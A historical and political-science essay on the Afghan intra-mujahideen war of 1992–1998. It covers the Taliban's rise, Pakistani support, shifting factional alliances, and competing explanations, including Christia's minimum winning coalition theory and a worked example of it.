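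Mazar-e Sharif is the closer comparison, because Junbish, Wahdat and Jamiat were all there. The garrison had surrendered by negotiation in March 1992, and Dostum's troops were far stronger than anyone else's in the area. The three parties divided power and avoided serious fighting in the city for almost two years, whereas Jamiat and Wahdat went to war in Kabul within months. Hostility between those parties therefore cannot explain the Kabul war by itself.

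The north was only partly peaceful. Local commanders who remained formally loyal to one of the parties abducted people for ransom, looted villages and murdered political rivals. When Dostum joined Hekmatyar in January 1994, his men fought Massoud's allies in Mazar-e Sharif as well. Hundreds died, and both sides executed prisoners. Dostum's local superiority had kept order while he was at peace with Massoud, but it did not stop the war in Kabul from spreading to Mazar-e Sharif once he changed sides.

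Ismail Khan, a member of Jamiat, governed Herat and faced no rival army comparable to those around Kabul. There is much less evidence on Herat than on Mazar-e Sharif, and Herat's residents may have suffered abuse even though the city had a working administration.

The lack of a locally dominant force was only one of the ways Kabul differed. The city was also a larger prize, because it contained the ministries, the central bank and the seat of a government that other countries recognised. Several armies were inside the city, and Hekmatyar's artillery was within range. The comparison is consistent with the claim that a stronger local force prevents fighting among victors, but it cannot separate that effect from the value of the capital. In Jalalabad, which was not the national capital, a council of rival leaders shared control and fought among themselves in October 1993, though their battle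 was short and far less destructive than the fighting in Kabul.

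## How the Taliban defeated the divided victors, 1994–1998

Kandahar, the main city of the Pashtun south, lacked a working administration like Herat's. Several armed forces held parts of the city in 1994, and according to Human Rights Watch's *Crisis of Impunity* (2001), residents had little protection from murder, rape, looting or extortion. Gunmen stripped the offices of aid agencies, hijacked their vehicles and threatened their staff. Commanders stopped trucks on the roads outside the city and demanded tolls. The Taliban began as a local movement against these commanders, and by 1998 they controlled most of Afghanistan.

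### Mullah Omar's movement

*Taliban* means "students". Most of the movement's leaders were mullahs from Kandahar province who had studied in Deobandi madrasas, or religious schools. The Deobandi movement is a branch of Sunni reformism that began in nineteenth-century India. Such schools had supplied many fighters for the war against the Soviet army, especially to Harakat-e Inqilab and the Khalis party. Mullah Mohammad Omar, the Taliban's leader, was a former fighter who had gone home to the village of Singesar in 1992 and run its madrasa. Commanders from other Pashtun parties and former members of Khalq joined him. The Taliban were therefore partly made up of men who had been on the winning side in 1992 and had regrouped.

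The Taliban's first operation, in early 1994, was an attack on the headquarters of a commander responsible for many rapes and murders. The details are uncertain because the Taliban later turned the attack into a legend. In October they took the border town of Spin Boldak and a large arms depot from Hezb-e Islami commanders. Two weeks later they freed a Pakistani trade convoy that other commanders were holding outside Kandahar. They then entered the city, where the commander loyal to Rabbani's government ordered his men not to resist. They acquired tanks, helicopters and MiG fighters there, and by December they had reached the outskirts of Kabul.

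### Surrender, payment and fighting

The Taliban may have bought the surrender of Kandahar. The journalist Anthony Davis, whom Human Rights Watch cites, noted rumours that the commander had received a massive bribe, and similar rumours followed most of the Taliban's later victories. Human Rights Watch states as fact that the Taliban used cash and other incentives to win over former mujahideen groups, particularly from Hezb-e Islami. But it gives no sums, so it is impossible to tell how much any one victory depended on money.

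The evidence is firmer that opponents changed sides or gave up without a battle, whatever their reasons. The political scientist Fotini Christia interviewed Afghan commanders and former Taliban leaders about these years. Her book *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* describes how, by the time the Taliban reached Kabul, their ranks were full of former fighters from other factions.

Public support for the Taliban made surrender easier. An American embassy cable of November 1994, declassified and published in *The Taliban File* (Gandhi 2003), reported that the Taliban offered hope to Afghans who were disgusted with national leaders for refusing to compromise and with local commanders for failing to provide security. A commander who resisted the Taliban might get no help from the people he had been taxing and robbing. By January 1995, visitors to Kandahar were also reporting that the Taliban had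 ordered women to stay at home and forbidden male doctors to treat them.

The Taliban also had to fight, with mixed results. An American who witnessed the fall of Herat in 1995 found them well organised, well financed and disciplined. But Massoud drove them away from Kabul in March 1995, and the northern factions twice drove them back from Mazar-e Sharif in 1997. They did best where their opponents were already divided or willing to bargain.

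### Pakistan's part

Pakistan had backed Hekmatyar for years, but he had failed to take Kabul. Benazir Bhutto, who became prime minister in 1993, wanted trade routes through Afghanistan to Central Asia and a move away from Hekmatyar and ISI. Her interior minister, Naseerullah Babar, ran much of the early aid to the Taliban. According to Ahmed Rashid, Pakistani state agencies gave the Taliban a telephone network, repaired roads, and worked on Kandahar's airport and the Taliban's fighter jets. Pakistani madrasa students crossed the border by bus to fight for the Taliban, and border officials knew about it.

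The evidence for arms supplies from Pakistan before the capture of Kabul is weaker. One informant told the American embassy that Pakistan's Frontier Corps, a paramilitary force under Babar's ministry, had provided artillery cover at Spin Boldak. Davis pointed out that no outsider saw the Taliban seize the depot there or knew what it contained. Talk of a vast captured arsenal could have been a cover story for weapons from Pakistan.

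*Pakistan* (Elias, 2007), another collection of American documents, includes more direct statements. In October 1995 Pakistan's ambassador to Afghanistan admitted that his country was in "the uncomfortable position of backing the Taliban". A Taliban official said in February 1996 that Pakistan had given them ammunition only once, in 1994, but had passed them money through Afghan traders. The clearest reports of military aid date from just after the Taliban took Kabul. An intelligence document from October 1996 described munitions convoys leaving Pakistan late in the evening with their cargo concealed. Another, from November, reported that the Frontier Corps was helping the Taliban with training, command and, when necessary, combat.

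Pakistan's government denied giving the Taliban military support. It later claimed that its aid up to the end of 1996 totaled only 20 million rupees, about half a million dollars. Gandhi (2004) published a cable in which the American ambassador, Thomas Simons, observed that this sum left out the Taliban's access to Pakistani wheat.

The Taliban also got money from trucking businesses in Quetta and Chaman, near the border, whose owners wanted a road without dozens of tolls. Duties on their trucks became the movement's most important official revenue. A Russian diplomat told the Americans in November 1995 that most of the Taliban's money came from Afghan traders, and that Iran was giving Rabbani's government more than Pakistan was giving the Taliban. If the Taliban official was right about the traders, some of the traders' money may have come from Pakistan.

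Pakistan had less control over the Taliban than its critics often assumed. The State Department concluded in December 1995 that Pakistan's influence "falls short of being able to call the shots". Pakistani aid helps explain how a movement from one province could equip and move an army so quickly, but not why that army met so little united resistance, since Hekmatyar had received years of Pakistani help without comparable success.

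### Charasiab and the death of Mazari

In January 1995 the Taliban advanced on Kabul from the south, which put Hekmatyar between them and Massoud. In February Hekmatyar abandoned his base at Charasiab and left behind large stores of weapons, including heavy rocket launchers. The Taliban moved into the base, apparently by agreement with Massoud, according to Human Rights Watch.

Massoud had good reason to allow it, because the Taliban had removed the artillery that had threatened him since 1992, and he could now turn on Wahdat, the remaining enemy inside the city. He attacked it with great force. Mazari then made a deal with the Taliban, the only nearby army that might protect him. But some Wahdat forces joined Massoud instead, and he launched a full-scale assault on the Taliban and drove them out of Charasiab. Mazari died in Taliban custody. The circumstances are disputed, but Human Rights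 Watch says the Taliban apparently killed him in retaliation for the defeat.

When Jamiat troops captured Karte Seh, a mainly Hazara district, in March, they looted whole streets and raped women, according to the US State Department. Medical workers knew of at least six rapes, and the true number was probably higher because few victims would report being raped.

For the first time since 1992, one side held all of Kabul and no enemy artillery stood at Charasiab. Rubin reports that an estimated 115,000 people returned to the city from Jalalabad after March 1995, and another 60,000 from Pakistan. Massoud had won control of Kabul by dealing with his enemies one at a time, and his success gave him less reason to share power with the rivals he had just beaten.

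### Herat and Hekmatyar's return

The Taliban turned west and in early September 1995 took the Shindand air base and then Herat. Ismail Khan fled to Iran with 300 to 600 followers, and the government lost its overland route to Iran, one of its suppliers. Human Rights Watch suspects a Pakistani role because the Taliban used mobile tactics that were new to them. The American witness blamed Ismail Khan's military and political ineptitude. Both could have contributed, since a badly led army would have been easier for outside planners to defeat.

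An angry crowd then destroyed Pakistan's embassy in Kabul and killed a member of its staff. The ambassador, who was injured, suspected that Rabbani's government had organised the attack. According to an American cable from the same week, Massoud's forces were still attacking Hekmatyar's. The government was using troops against a rival who had lost most of his heavy weapons, even though it had just lost the largest city in the west.

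In June 1996 Hekmatyar joined Rabbani's government as prime minister, the post that the Islamabad Accord had given him in March 1993. His agreement might have ended the bombardment of Kabul in 1993, but he now brought few troops or weapons to the city's defence. Human Rights Watch describes his membership of the government as nominal and says he continued to fight Massoud.

The Taliban captured Jalalabad on 11 September 1996 and Kabul about two weeks later. Massoud withdrew to the north with most of his army intact. The Taliban soon closed the militant training camps associated with Hekmatyar and Sayyaf, but left others open, including some linked to Osama bin Laden.

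### Why the factions did not unite sooner

The parties had never fully united even against the Soviet army, and a shared enemy often fails to unite groups fully. The political scientist Costantino Pischedda, reviewing Christia's book in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* by McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues (2013), lists several rebel groups that fought each other while fighting a much stronger government. Algeria's National Liberation Front, for example, destroyed a rival movement in the 1950s during its war with France. Pischedda chose his cases because they go against Christia's theory, so they do not show how common this is.

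Unlike the Soviet army, the Taliban were also a possible partner, because each faction had a nearer and more familiar enemy whom the Taliban might weaken or destroy. The leaders rarely explained their reasoning, so the expected gains in this table are inferred from their situation.

| Faction | Dealings with the Taliban | Likely gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamiat | Apparently agreed to their taking Charasiab, February 1995 | Hekmatyar's guns gone, and troops free to attack Wahdat | Lost Herat that September and Kabul a year later |
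| Mazari's Wahdat | Made a deal with them, early 1995 | Protection from Massoud | Mazari died in their custody |
| Junbish | Accepted Pakistani requests to cooperate with them on trade routes, December 1994 | A weaker government in Kabul and a free hand in the north | The Taliban invaded the north in 1997 |
| Hezb-e Islami | Lost Spin Boldak and Charasiab to them; many commanders joined them | Money or safety for the commanders | Hekmatyar had little left to offer the government in 1996 |

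Dostum's case is the best documented. An American cable of January 1995 reported that Pakistani officials had told him not to worry about the Taliban, because Pakistan could take care of them. Taliban representatives told him that they had no territorial ambitions in the north and that he should not oppose them. As late as 1996, according to Rubin, Dostum's forces intermittently attacked a Massoud-backed council of former mujahideen around Kunduz.

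In February 1995, Taliban leaders in Kandahar told American diplomats that they planned to take Kabul, disarm rival commanders and put the whole country under one government. They said they wanted peace, but that "anyone who gets in our way will be crushed." This plan threatened every faction, but the movement was only months old, and faction leaders could reasonably doubt that it would become strong enough to carry the plan out. At the end of 1995, the State Department said the Taliban were still "an unknown quantity" to many of Afghanistan's neighbours.

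Rabbani treated the Taliban as a party to the negotiations. One of his advisers told American diplomats in February 1995 that the president would probably not hand over power to an interim council until the Taliban agreed to join it. The condition gave Rabbani grounds to stay in office and added to his opponents' reasons for wanting him out.

Pakistan was also trying to build an alliance, but against the government in Kabul. Its foreign minister, Assef Ali, told an American official in October 1995 that Pakistan's main message to Rabbani's opponents was to unite against his government, but not to attack the capital. The factions' patrons had never agreed on a single Afghan leader, and now Pakistan, one of the most powerful patrons, was trying to keep Massoud's rivals aligned against him.

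Christia adds that the weaker members of an alliance fear what the strongest will do to them after victory, a commitment problem that would have existed even without Pakistan. A joint defence of Kabul would have protected Massoud first. Hekmatyar and Dostum had no guarantee that he would still share power once the Taliban had gone, and he had broken with both of them before. The alliance became less dangerous for his partners only after he lost Kabul, because he no longer held the city they had been fighting over.

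### The northern alliance after Kabul

The Taliban's main opponents formed the United Front in 1996, after Kabul fell. Foreigners usually called it the Northern Alliance, although it was a different coalition from the one that took Mazar-e Sharif in 1992. It brought together Jamiat, Junbish, Wahdat, Harakat and Ittihad, with Rabbani as nominal president. Iran supplied it, and Russia later did too.

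Jamiat and Wahdat had fought a war against each other in west Kabul less than two years before, and they did not now merge their armies. Human Rights Watch describes four separate centres of power: Massoud's at Taloqan, Dostum's at Shiberghan, Wahdat's at Bamian, and a shared one at Mazar-e Sharif. Dostum was formally the government's deputy president and its military commander in the north, but the leaders kept separate chains of command and never agreed on a common strategy. They also depended on different foreign patrons, whose interests deepened their divisions.

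The alliance could therefore hold several fronts, but it could not easily stop a member from making a separate peace. It proved weakest inside Junbish, which had seemed one of the country's strongest forces.

### Malik at Mazar-e Sharif

General Abdul Malik Pahlawan was one of Dostum's deputies. He blamed Dostum for the murder of his brother, another Junbish general, and negotiated secretly with the Taliban. On 19 May 1997 he turned on Dostum and arrested Junbish commanders and as many as 5,000 soldiers. Dostum went into exile. Malik let the Taliban into Mazar-e Sharif, and on 25 May Pakistan recognised them as the government of Afghanistan. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates followed over the next two days.

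Human Rights Watch reported that Malik apparently believed he had an agreement to share power. Outlook India's *Juggernaut Stumbles* describes how it broke down. Malik met the Taliban's foreign minister, Mullah Mohammad Ghaus, and asked for posts for the commanders who had helped to overthrow Dostum. Malik walked out because the Taliban wanted to keep all the posts and disarm his men.

Without his soldiers, he could not have made the Taliban keep their side of the bargain. According to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, he changed sides two days after making the agreement, once he saw that his group would have less power than he had hoped.

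Human Rights Watch says the alliance fell apart after Taliban troops began to disarm Hazaras in the city, who resisted. The Hazaras had never been party to the deal, and they may have fired the first shots. Malik's men joined them against the Taliban, who were trapped, and hundreds of Taliban died in the streets. Malik's forces took about 3,000 prisoners and executed nearly all of them, shooting some in the desert and throwing others down wells, where they killed them with grenades.

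The coup and the battle had shattered Dostum's organisation. Malik regained three northern provinces, but the Taliban kept Kunduz, where the local Pashtun council had sided with them. The Taliban flew in reinforcements from Kabul and attacked Mazar-e Sharif again in September 1997, with help from several defecting commanders. The defenders pushed them back once more, and the retreating troops killed at least 86 villagers.

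On 8 August 1998 the Taliban took Mazar-e Sharif in their third attack and killed at least 2,000 people there, most of them Hazara civilians. Human Rights Watch found that the 1997 killings of Taliban prisoners had motivated those who took part in the massacre. The new Taliban governor publicly accused the Hazaras of murdering the prisoners, although Human Rights Watch attributes the killings to Malik's men.

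Junbish lost all its territory that year, and many of its commanders joined the Taliban. The Taliban took Bamian in September. In October Sayyid Muhammad Akbari, the leader of a breakaway faction of Wahdat, also joined them. By then the Taliban held almost 90 per cent of the country, and Massoud's forces in the north-east were the main army still opposing them.

### Did the war end in 1996 or 1998?

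The date depends on which conflict a historian is describing. *The Afghan Intra-Mujahedin War, 1992–1998* (Christia 2012) treats the whole period as a single war. Christia, who studies how armed groups choose allies, argues that groups switching sides decided the war's major outcomes more than fighting did. Groups continued to switch sides after the fall of Kabul, most dramatically in Mazar-e Sharif, but this mattered much less once the Taliban had defeated most of the groups that could still do so.

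Other writers end the civil war in 1996, when the Islamic State of Afghanistan lost its capital and the main surviving factions took the same side. The Afghanistan Justice Project separates the civil war of 1992–96 from a "United Front period" of 1996–98, though it covers both in one chapter. Human Rights Watch also starts a new phase with the Taliban's capture of Kabul.

For the question of whether victors turn on each other, 1996 is the better end date, because after it the main front no longer ran between the parties that had won in 1992. The boundary is imperfect, since Malik's coup was a conflict inside one of those parties and the Taliban had absorbed many former mujahideen. Fighting continued after both dates. In September 1998 rockets hit a crowded night market in northern Kabul, and estimates of the dead in the two-day attack ranged from 76 to 180. Most observers blamed Massoud's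 forces, then about 25 miles north of the city, but his spokesman denied that they had targeted civilians.

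## Why the victors fought: the competing explanations

Any explanation of the war has to account for at least three facts. In 1992 Hekmatyar attacked a government that had offered his party the post of prime minister. In January 1994 Dostum, who had helped Massoud take Kabul, joined Hekmatyar against Massoud, although Hekmatyar had spent much of 1992 demanding that Dostum's men leave the city. And the factions kept fighting for more than four years, although they were ruining the capital they all wanted.

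Writers at the time tended to blame particular actors, often Hekmatyar or a foreign government. Later scholars paid more attention to why the leaders could not make a settlement hold.

### Hekmatyar as a spoiler

In the study of peace negotiations, a spoiler is a leader or party that uses violence to wreck a settlement. A Reuters report in Dawn described Hezb-e Islami as a spoiler in the war, and added that the party had often fought rival mujahideen more than it fought Soviet forces. On this view, the other leaders might have governed together, however badly, if Hekmatyar had let them.

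Hekmatyar's earlier conduct supports this. His constant demands for a disproportionate share of power made unity especially difficult, according to Human Rights Watch's *Historical Background*, which relies here on Rubin and the political scientist Amin Saikal. In May 1992 the government agreed to make Hekmatyar himself prime minister, but within days his men were fighting it again.

But Hekmatyar did accept a settlement in June 1996, after he had lost his base and most of his heavy weapons, so his terms depended on his strength. Outlook India's *An Uncertain Alliance* reports that Rabbani apparently made him a generous offer in the hope that he would bring in his former allies Dostum, Mojaddedi and Karim Khalili of Wahdat. None of them was willing to make a deal, and a broad coalition did not form even though the most obstinate leader of 1992 had settled.

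Hekmatyar's refusal to enter Kabul as prime minister in 1993 is open to more than one reading. The Library of Congress attributes it to his "well-known caution" and his preference for his command centre at Charasiab, while Outlook India attributes it to fear. He might have kept his army outside the capital because he wanted to wreck the government, or because he thought his new colleagues might kill him.

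Hekmatyar did not start all the fighting. Ittihad and Wahdat fought each other in west Kabul over their own quarrels, and Rabbani gave his partners a separate grievance by staying in office. Hekmatyar's ambition explains the battles of May to August 1992 well, but not why Dostum and Mazari, whose districts he had shelled that August, later chose to fight beside him. It also only partly explains the war's length, because he could not have threatened Massoud from inside the city without those allies.

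### Ethnic fear

The resistance parties were more ethnically mixed in the 1980s, but by 1992 party and ethnic group overlapped closely. The government had also stopped protecting anyone, so a Hazara family in west Kabul depended on Wahdat for safety, while Pashtuns nearby looked to Ittihad. Each community could see the other's gunmen as a threat even if those gunmen had come only to defend their own people. That fear became well founded once fighters began choosing captives by the ethnic group on their identity papers.

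Najibullah's army also split partly along ethnic lines, and Hekmatyar appealed to Pashtun feeling when he demanded that Dostum's Uzbek militia leave. So ethnic fear helps explain the violence against civilians and some of the support for Hekmatyar in 1992.

Ethnicity is much less useful for explaining who fought beside whom. Dorronsoro (2007), in *Kabul at War (1992-1996)*, argues that the factions pursued rational strategies whose combined result none had foreseen, and rejects the popular belief that irrational ethnic divisions produced the conflict. Dostum's switch supports him, since it put Uzbeks on the same side as the Pashtun party that had wanted them out of Kabul.

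Shared ethnicity can even set armed groups against each other. *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Balcells, Chen and Pischedda, 2022) covers 665 pairs of rebel groups that fought the same government at the same time between 1946 and 2015. Pairs that shared an ethnicity were not significantly more likely to ally than other pairs. Such groups usually have compatible political aims, but they distrust each other because either one could fairly easily destroy the other and take over its followers. Hekmatyar's feuds with other Pashtun leaders in the 1980s fit this pattern.

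Shared ideology had a clearer effect. Balcells and colleagues estimated that two groups had a 40 per cent chance of alliance in a given year if both were Marxist or both were Islamist and of the same sect, compared with 24 per cent for other pairs. But this does not explain the 1994 coalition either, because its members had no ideology in common.

### Foreign patrons

Each of the main factions had a foreign backer, and the backers wanted different things.

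| Faction | Patron | Change during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Hezb-e Islami | Pakistan | Pakistan turned to the Taliban from late 1994 |
| Ittihad | Saudi officials or private donors | None recorded |
| Wahdat | Iran | Iran was also supporting Rabbani's government by 1995 |
| Junbish | Uzbekistan | Support recorded from 1994 |
| Rabbani's government | Iran, and later Russia | Both went on to supply the United Front |

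The entry for Uzbekistan is the weakest because it comes from a Fandom wiki article, *War in Afghanistan (1992–1996 period)*, and the size of any Uzbek contribution is unknown. Russia matters little to the outbreak of the war, because Moscow had just cut off its only Afghan client and did not become a significant supplier again until later.

The Library of Congress describes interference by neighbouring states as a major factor even before the Soviet withdrawal, and says it became profoundly destabilising once the government fell in 1992. Afghan rivalries became increasingly tied to communities on both sides of the country's borders. A faction without a patron might have had to accept poor terms after a defeat, but Hekmatyar could withdraw to Charasiab and wait for supplies.

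This explanation accounts for some of Hekmatyar's confidence in 1992, because Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United States had given him far more weapons than he could have obtained through popular support alone. It also helps explain the war's length, although the evidence on supplies during the war is much thinner than for the 1980s. All the factions had large stocks left over from fighting the Soviet army, so nobody can say how many months of fighting the later aid added.

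The patrons had less control over their clients' politics. Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran had all pressed for the Islamabad Accord but could not make the leaders carry it out. The 1994 coalition also included both a party that Pakistan had supported and one that Iran had founded, despite the patrons' rivalries. Balcells and colleagues found that rebel groups were more likely to ally if the same state supported both, but the three parties in this coalition had different patrons. No source shows that Uzbekistan told Dostum to change sides, and his exclusion from both peace agreements gave him enough reason to do so.

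### The collapse of the state and the army

In a December 1996 essay, Rubin gave the destruction of Afghanistan's fragile state and political institutions as the first reason people were still fleeing their homes. The superpowers, and later the neighbouring states, had armed virtually every social group and would-be leader in a country that was already poor and weakly governed. After April 1992 no Afghan institution was strong enough to restrain the people who held these weapons.

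Dorronsoro also begins with the destruction of the state. In his account, Kabul came to stand for the state, so a faction that held the city could claim to govern the country. Kabul was also a central economic prize and a place where opposing social groups fought each other. This helps explain why leaders with secure territory elsewhere committed so much to the fight for the capital.

Human Rights Watch observes that the battles in west Kabul became increasingly meaningless, because the buildings that Ittihad and Wahdat were fighting over were turning to rubble. A desire for property alone therefore doesn't explain why the parties kept fighting. The government's claim to represent Afghanistan did not depend on the condition of its offices, and neither party in west Kabul could withdraw without exposing its own people to the other.

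The collapse of the state explains the fighting in 1992 well. Hekmatyar saw a capital without an army of its own, and he had allies inside the ministries and a large force nearby. The collapse also explains why truces failed, since there were no neutral police or soldiers to keep the parties apart. But central authority had also disappeared in Herat and Mazar-e Sharif, where local rulers kept reasonable order for some time. The collapse was therefore not enough to cause a war like Kabul's.

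The collapse of the state was also partly an effect of the rivalry it is supposed to explain. Hekmatyar and Massoud had spent months recruiting officers inside Najibullah's army, and the army broke apart along the lines of those contacts. Once the state had gone, its absence was constant, so it cannot explain why Dostum changed sides in 1994 rather than in 1992 or 1996.

### The failed transition and American disengagement

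Another explanation is that outsiders could have prevented the war by managing Najibullah's departure better. According to Human Rights Watch, there were few international efforts to stop the armed groups from fragmenting further after the Soviet withdrawal. Governments left most of the work to the office of the UN Secretary-General, which lacked the political weight to make the parties compromise. The United States was losing interest in Afghanistan, though it continued to arm the mujahideen until the end of 1991.

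The timing in 1992 supports this argument. The United States and Pakistan pressed Najibullah to promise to resign before anyone was ready to replace him, and his government dissolved within a month. They put no comparable pressure on the parties to stay out of Kabul. If an international force had held the airport, the ministries and the arms depots in April, neither Hekmatyar nor Massoud would have needed to race to seize them.

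The UN's actual plan had less chance of working. Even if the council of exiles had arrived on time, it would have entered a city surrounded by armies, and Mojaddedi's two months as president showed how little a leader could do there without troops. The council might have lasted no longer than he did. Only a substantial force would have changed the parties' calculations, and no government had offered one.

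Dostum's switch came nearly two years after this failure and had more immediate causes. The failed transition is more relevant to the war's length, because outside powers repeated the mistake in 1993, when mediators again obtained signatures without supplying anyone to enforce the agreement.

### The commitment problem

Enforcement matters so much because of the commitment problem. A bargain fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power has grown. Even if the party is sincere when it makes the promise, it will later be able to take more, and without enforcement nothing will stop it.

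Suppose two factions both want a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. Each can therefore expect 40 from war, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. An even split, with 50 for each, looks easy to agree on.

Now suppose that the settlement requires one faction to hand over its artillery, which would give the other an 80 per cent chance of winning a new war. The stronger faction could then expect 70 from fighting, so it could reopen the bargain and demand at least that much, leaving the disarmed faction with 30 or less. The faction asked to disarm would do better to fight now and expect 40, even though both sides know that an even split would be better than war.

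Massoud and Hekmatyar were both in this position from May 1992, Massoud because of Dostum's troops and Hekmatyar because of his artillery. A neutral army could have solved the problem by guaranteeing the weaker party's share. Without one, Hekmatyar had reason to refuse office in 1992 even if he wanted peace, so his refusal is weaker evidence of bad faith than it first appears.

This does not clear him of responsibility. A commitment problem explains why he kept an army outside Kabul, but he did not need to bombard the whole city in August to protect himself.

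### Christia's theory

Most earlier work on commitment problems in civil wars dealt with rebels and the state they were fighting. Christia applied the idea to allies. In her theory, an armed group wants to win and to keep as much power as possible afterward. A larger alliance is more likely to win but leaves less power for each member.

Groups therefore aim for a minimum winning coalition, an alliance that is strong enough to win but would not be if any member left. This avoids giving a share to partners they don't need.

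As the alliance nears victory, its weaker members have to consider what the strongest will do once there is no enemy left and no outsider to enforce the agreement. The strongest might purge or subordinate them, so a weak member may prefer to change sides and prolong the war. *Quantitative Testing on the Universe of Cases of Multiparty Civil Wars* (2012), a chapter of Christia's book, describes how a group that becomes stronger on the battlefield risks alienating its partners, although success makes the group itself less likely to split.

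The exception is when one group is strong enough to win alone. The others cannot stop it even by combining, and some join it on whatever terms they can get. Otherwise, Christia expects groups to keep defecting and forming new alliances, especially when they are about equally strong. She predicts that alliances will change more often in a war like Lebanon's, where the government was weak, than in one like Guatemala's, where it was strong.

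Groups can also split. They usually contain smaller regional or personal followings that predate the war. A defeat tends to hurt some of these more than others, and local leaders who have lost heavily may leave or try to seize control of the group. Each split changes the balance of power and can lead groups to change alliances again. Christia argues that her theory would have predicted the splits in the Hazara and Uzbek forces. The theory only partly explains Malik's 1997 coup, because he also had a personal grievance against Dostum.

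In her account, leaders choose their allies first and then justify the choice by appealing to religion, language or ethnicity. They need this justification because their followers care about identity, even if the leaders' choice did not depend on it.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, five factions have a total power of 100: A has 35, B 25, C 20, D 12 and E 8. An alliance wins if its combined power exceeds 50, and its members divide the spoils in proportion to their power. E is neutral for the moment, and C is deciding whom to join.

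| Alliance | Combined power | C's share of the spoils | Strongest member's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 55 | 36.4% | A, 63.6% |
| B, C and D | 57 | 35.1% | B, 43.9% |
| B, C and E | 53 | 37.7% | B, 47.2% |
| A, B and C | 80 | 25.0% | A, 43.8% |

While E stays neutral, C is promised its largest share, 36 per cent, in an alliance with A. But A would hold 64 per cent of that alliance's power after victory, so C could not stop it from taking everything. In an alliance with B and D, C is promised only 35 per cent, but no member is stronger than the other two combined. If B attacked C, then C and D would have a combined power of 32 against B's 25.

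C gives up so little by choosing B and D over A that even slight distrust of A would make it prefer them. If B and D were certain to keep their word, C would do better with them whenever it thought A more than 3.5 per cent likely to cheat. If C saw a 10 per cent chance of losing its share with B and D, it would still prefer them once the risk with A exceeded about 13 per cent. Both figures assume that a faction gets nothing if its partners cheat.

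C isn't entirely safe from B and D, because any two of the three can defeat the third. B and D could attack C with a combined strength of 37 against C's 20. But D has good reason to refuse, because defeating C would leave it alone with B, which is twice as strong as D.

Suppose that E gives up its neutrality and offers to join B and C. They would no longer need D, and dropping it would raise C's share to 38 per cent and B's to 47 per cent. D would then approach A. Together those two have 47, and they would need only to win over E to reach 55. One alliance has broken and others are forming, although the factions' beliefs and hatreds have not changed.

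### The evidence from 53 wars

Christia built her theory on the Afghan war of 1992–1998 and the Bosnian war of 1992–1995. She then tested it on the Afghan war of 1978–1989, local commanders in Afghanistan, Bosnia in the Second World War, and 53 civil wars with three or more internal warring groups.

For the later Afghan war, Christia supplemented her interviews with wartime decrees, religious rulings and declassified American documents. She also digitised Soviet maps and traced the territory each group held over time, to compare changes in power with changes of alliance. Territory is a rough measure of power in this war, because Hekmatyar's artillery could threaten all of Kabul from a fairly small area south of the city.

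Each of the 53 wars caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. According to Christia, the parties changed alliances at least once in 45 of them and three or more times in 27. On average, alliances changed about once every three years. In the average war, 46 per cent of the original groups split or suffered an internal takeover, and only six wars had no splits or takeovers.

Alliances shifted more often in Kabul than in most civil wars. Wahdat changed sides at the end of 1992, Junbish in January 1994, and part of Wahdat again in early 1995. That is about one major change a year from April 1992, or three times Christia's average, though she may count changes differently.

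These figures are strong evidence that identity alone does not determine alliances. A group's language and religion hardly change during a war, so they cannot by themselves explain why it switches sides. But frequent switching does not prove that shifts in power caused it. Christia's comparison between wars is more direct evidence of this. In her reply to her critics in McAllister and colleagues, she reported that groups changed alliances less often in wars where the government was much stronger than the rebels, as her theory predicts.

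In her appendix, Christia compared 36 multiparty wars with two-sided wars in an existing dataset and found that the multiparty wars lasted eight years longer on average. In a statistical model of duration, they lasted 2.2 times as long. Having many parties may well prolong a war by making settlements harder. But a long war could also produce more parties, because new groups have more time to form. The Afghan war of 1992–1996 was short by this standard, but it came in the middle of a much longer conflict.

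### Criticisms of the theory

In McAllister and colleagues, Pischedda mainly objects that Christia took the minimum winning coalition from the study of elections, where victory is immediate. In a civil war, a small winning alliance may need years to defeat its enemies, and its members can suffer heavy losses or even be defeated. In the invented example, the alliance of B, C and D has 57 points of power and would no longer be winning if commanders with 7 points deserted, while the alliance of A, B and C could lose all of B and still win. A cautious faction might accept a smaller share in return for that margin.

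Christia answered that winning as the weaker partner can also badly hurt a group. A group that expects its ally to destroy it has little to gain from a quick victory. This argument is convincing when a group's survival is at stake, but less so when the group would lose only some ministries. *The Crying Game*, a dissertation on alliances in civil wars, argues that local armed groups join alliances to survive rather than to win. This is closer to Christia's view than it sounds, because she also counts survival as part of winning. Mazari's deal with the Taliban in 1995 was almost certainly about survival. Dostum was more secure in January 1994 because he held his own territory in the north.

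Minimum winning coalitions are also hard to identify in practice. Pischedda objects that Christia often shows a weak member leaving a growing alliance for another without showing that the first had become the stronger of the two. His best example is Bosnia, where Muslims and Croats fought each other in 1993 and 1994, although the Serbs were stronger than either, and reunited only under intense American pressure. Christia replied that local balances of power had come to matter more than the national one, but conceded that researchers still needed to work out when this happens.

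That concession also affects Afghanistan, where Jamiat, Junbish and Wahdat were sharing power in Mazar-e Sharif while two of them fought in Kabul. A researcher who chooses between the local and the national balance after the event can make the theory fit almost any outcome.

Pischedda also suggested that rebel groups often fight for leadership of the rebellion long before any alliance is close to winning, especially if they claim to represent the same people. This explains Hekmatyar's attacks on other resistance parties in the 1980s better than Christia's theory does. Christia defended her theory as probabilistic, so that individual exceptions do not refute it.

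The political scientist Paul Staniland thought that few scholars hold the position Christia attacked, that ethnic distance determines alliances. She answered by citing several who treat ethnic groups as united once a war begins. Staniland's other point, that Christia takes the armed groups as given, is more important for Afghanistan. The groups' internal organisation affected what they could do with outside help, which may be why Pakistan's support achieved more with the Taliban than with Hekmatyar. The Taliban also stayed united after setbacks that might have split another movement. Massoud never joined them, even when a leader concerned only with being on the winning side might have.

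Zachariah Mampilly, another reviewer, objected that Christia gives ordinary fighters too little influence. When a Tamil Tiger commander in Sri Lanka defected to the government side in 2004, many of his men deserted rather than follow him. Christia accepted that this happens but held that leaders still have wide freedom to manipulate their followers. Afghan commanders also deserted their leaders, so neither Hekmatyar nor Dostum could assume that all their followers would accept a new alliance.

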